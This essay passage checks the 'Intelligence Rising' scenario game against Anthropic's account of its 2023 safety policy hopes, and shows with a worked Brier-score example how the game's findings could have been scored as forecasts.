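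Anthropic has since described what it hoped its first safety policy, from September 2023, would do. It hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. It also hoped that the world would see the dangers clearly by the time models became very capable, so that governments would help with the hardest safeguards. By February 2026 it accepted that this had not happened. Someone who relied on Intelligence Rising would rightly have been more pessimistic than Anthropic about governments, but might not have expected competitors to copy each other's safety policies.

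The designers could have made their findings as easy to score as a written forecast by giving, for example, a probability that a leading US developer would delay training a model by at least a month for safety reasons before the end of 2026. No team in their runs delayed deployment over safety, so a reader might have said 10%. The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts, squares the gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens. The reader would have scored (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gets 0.25. The designers could fairly object that their finding was about deploying a finished system, not starting to train one, but a forecast written down in 2024 would have made clear which they meant.
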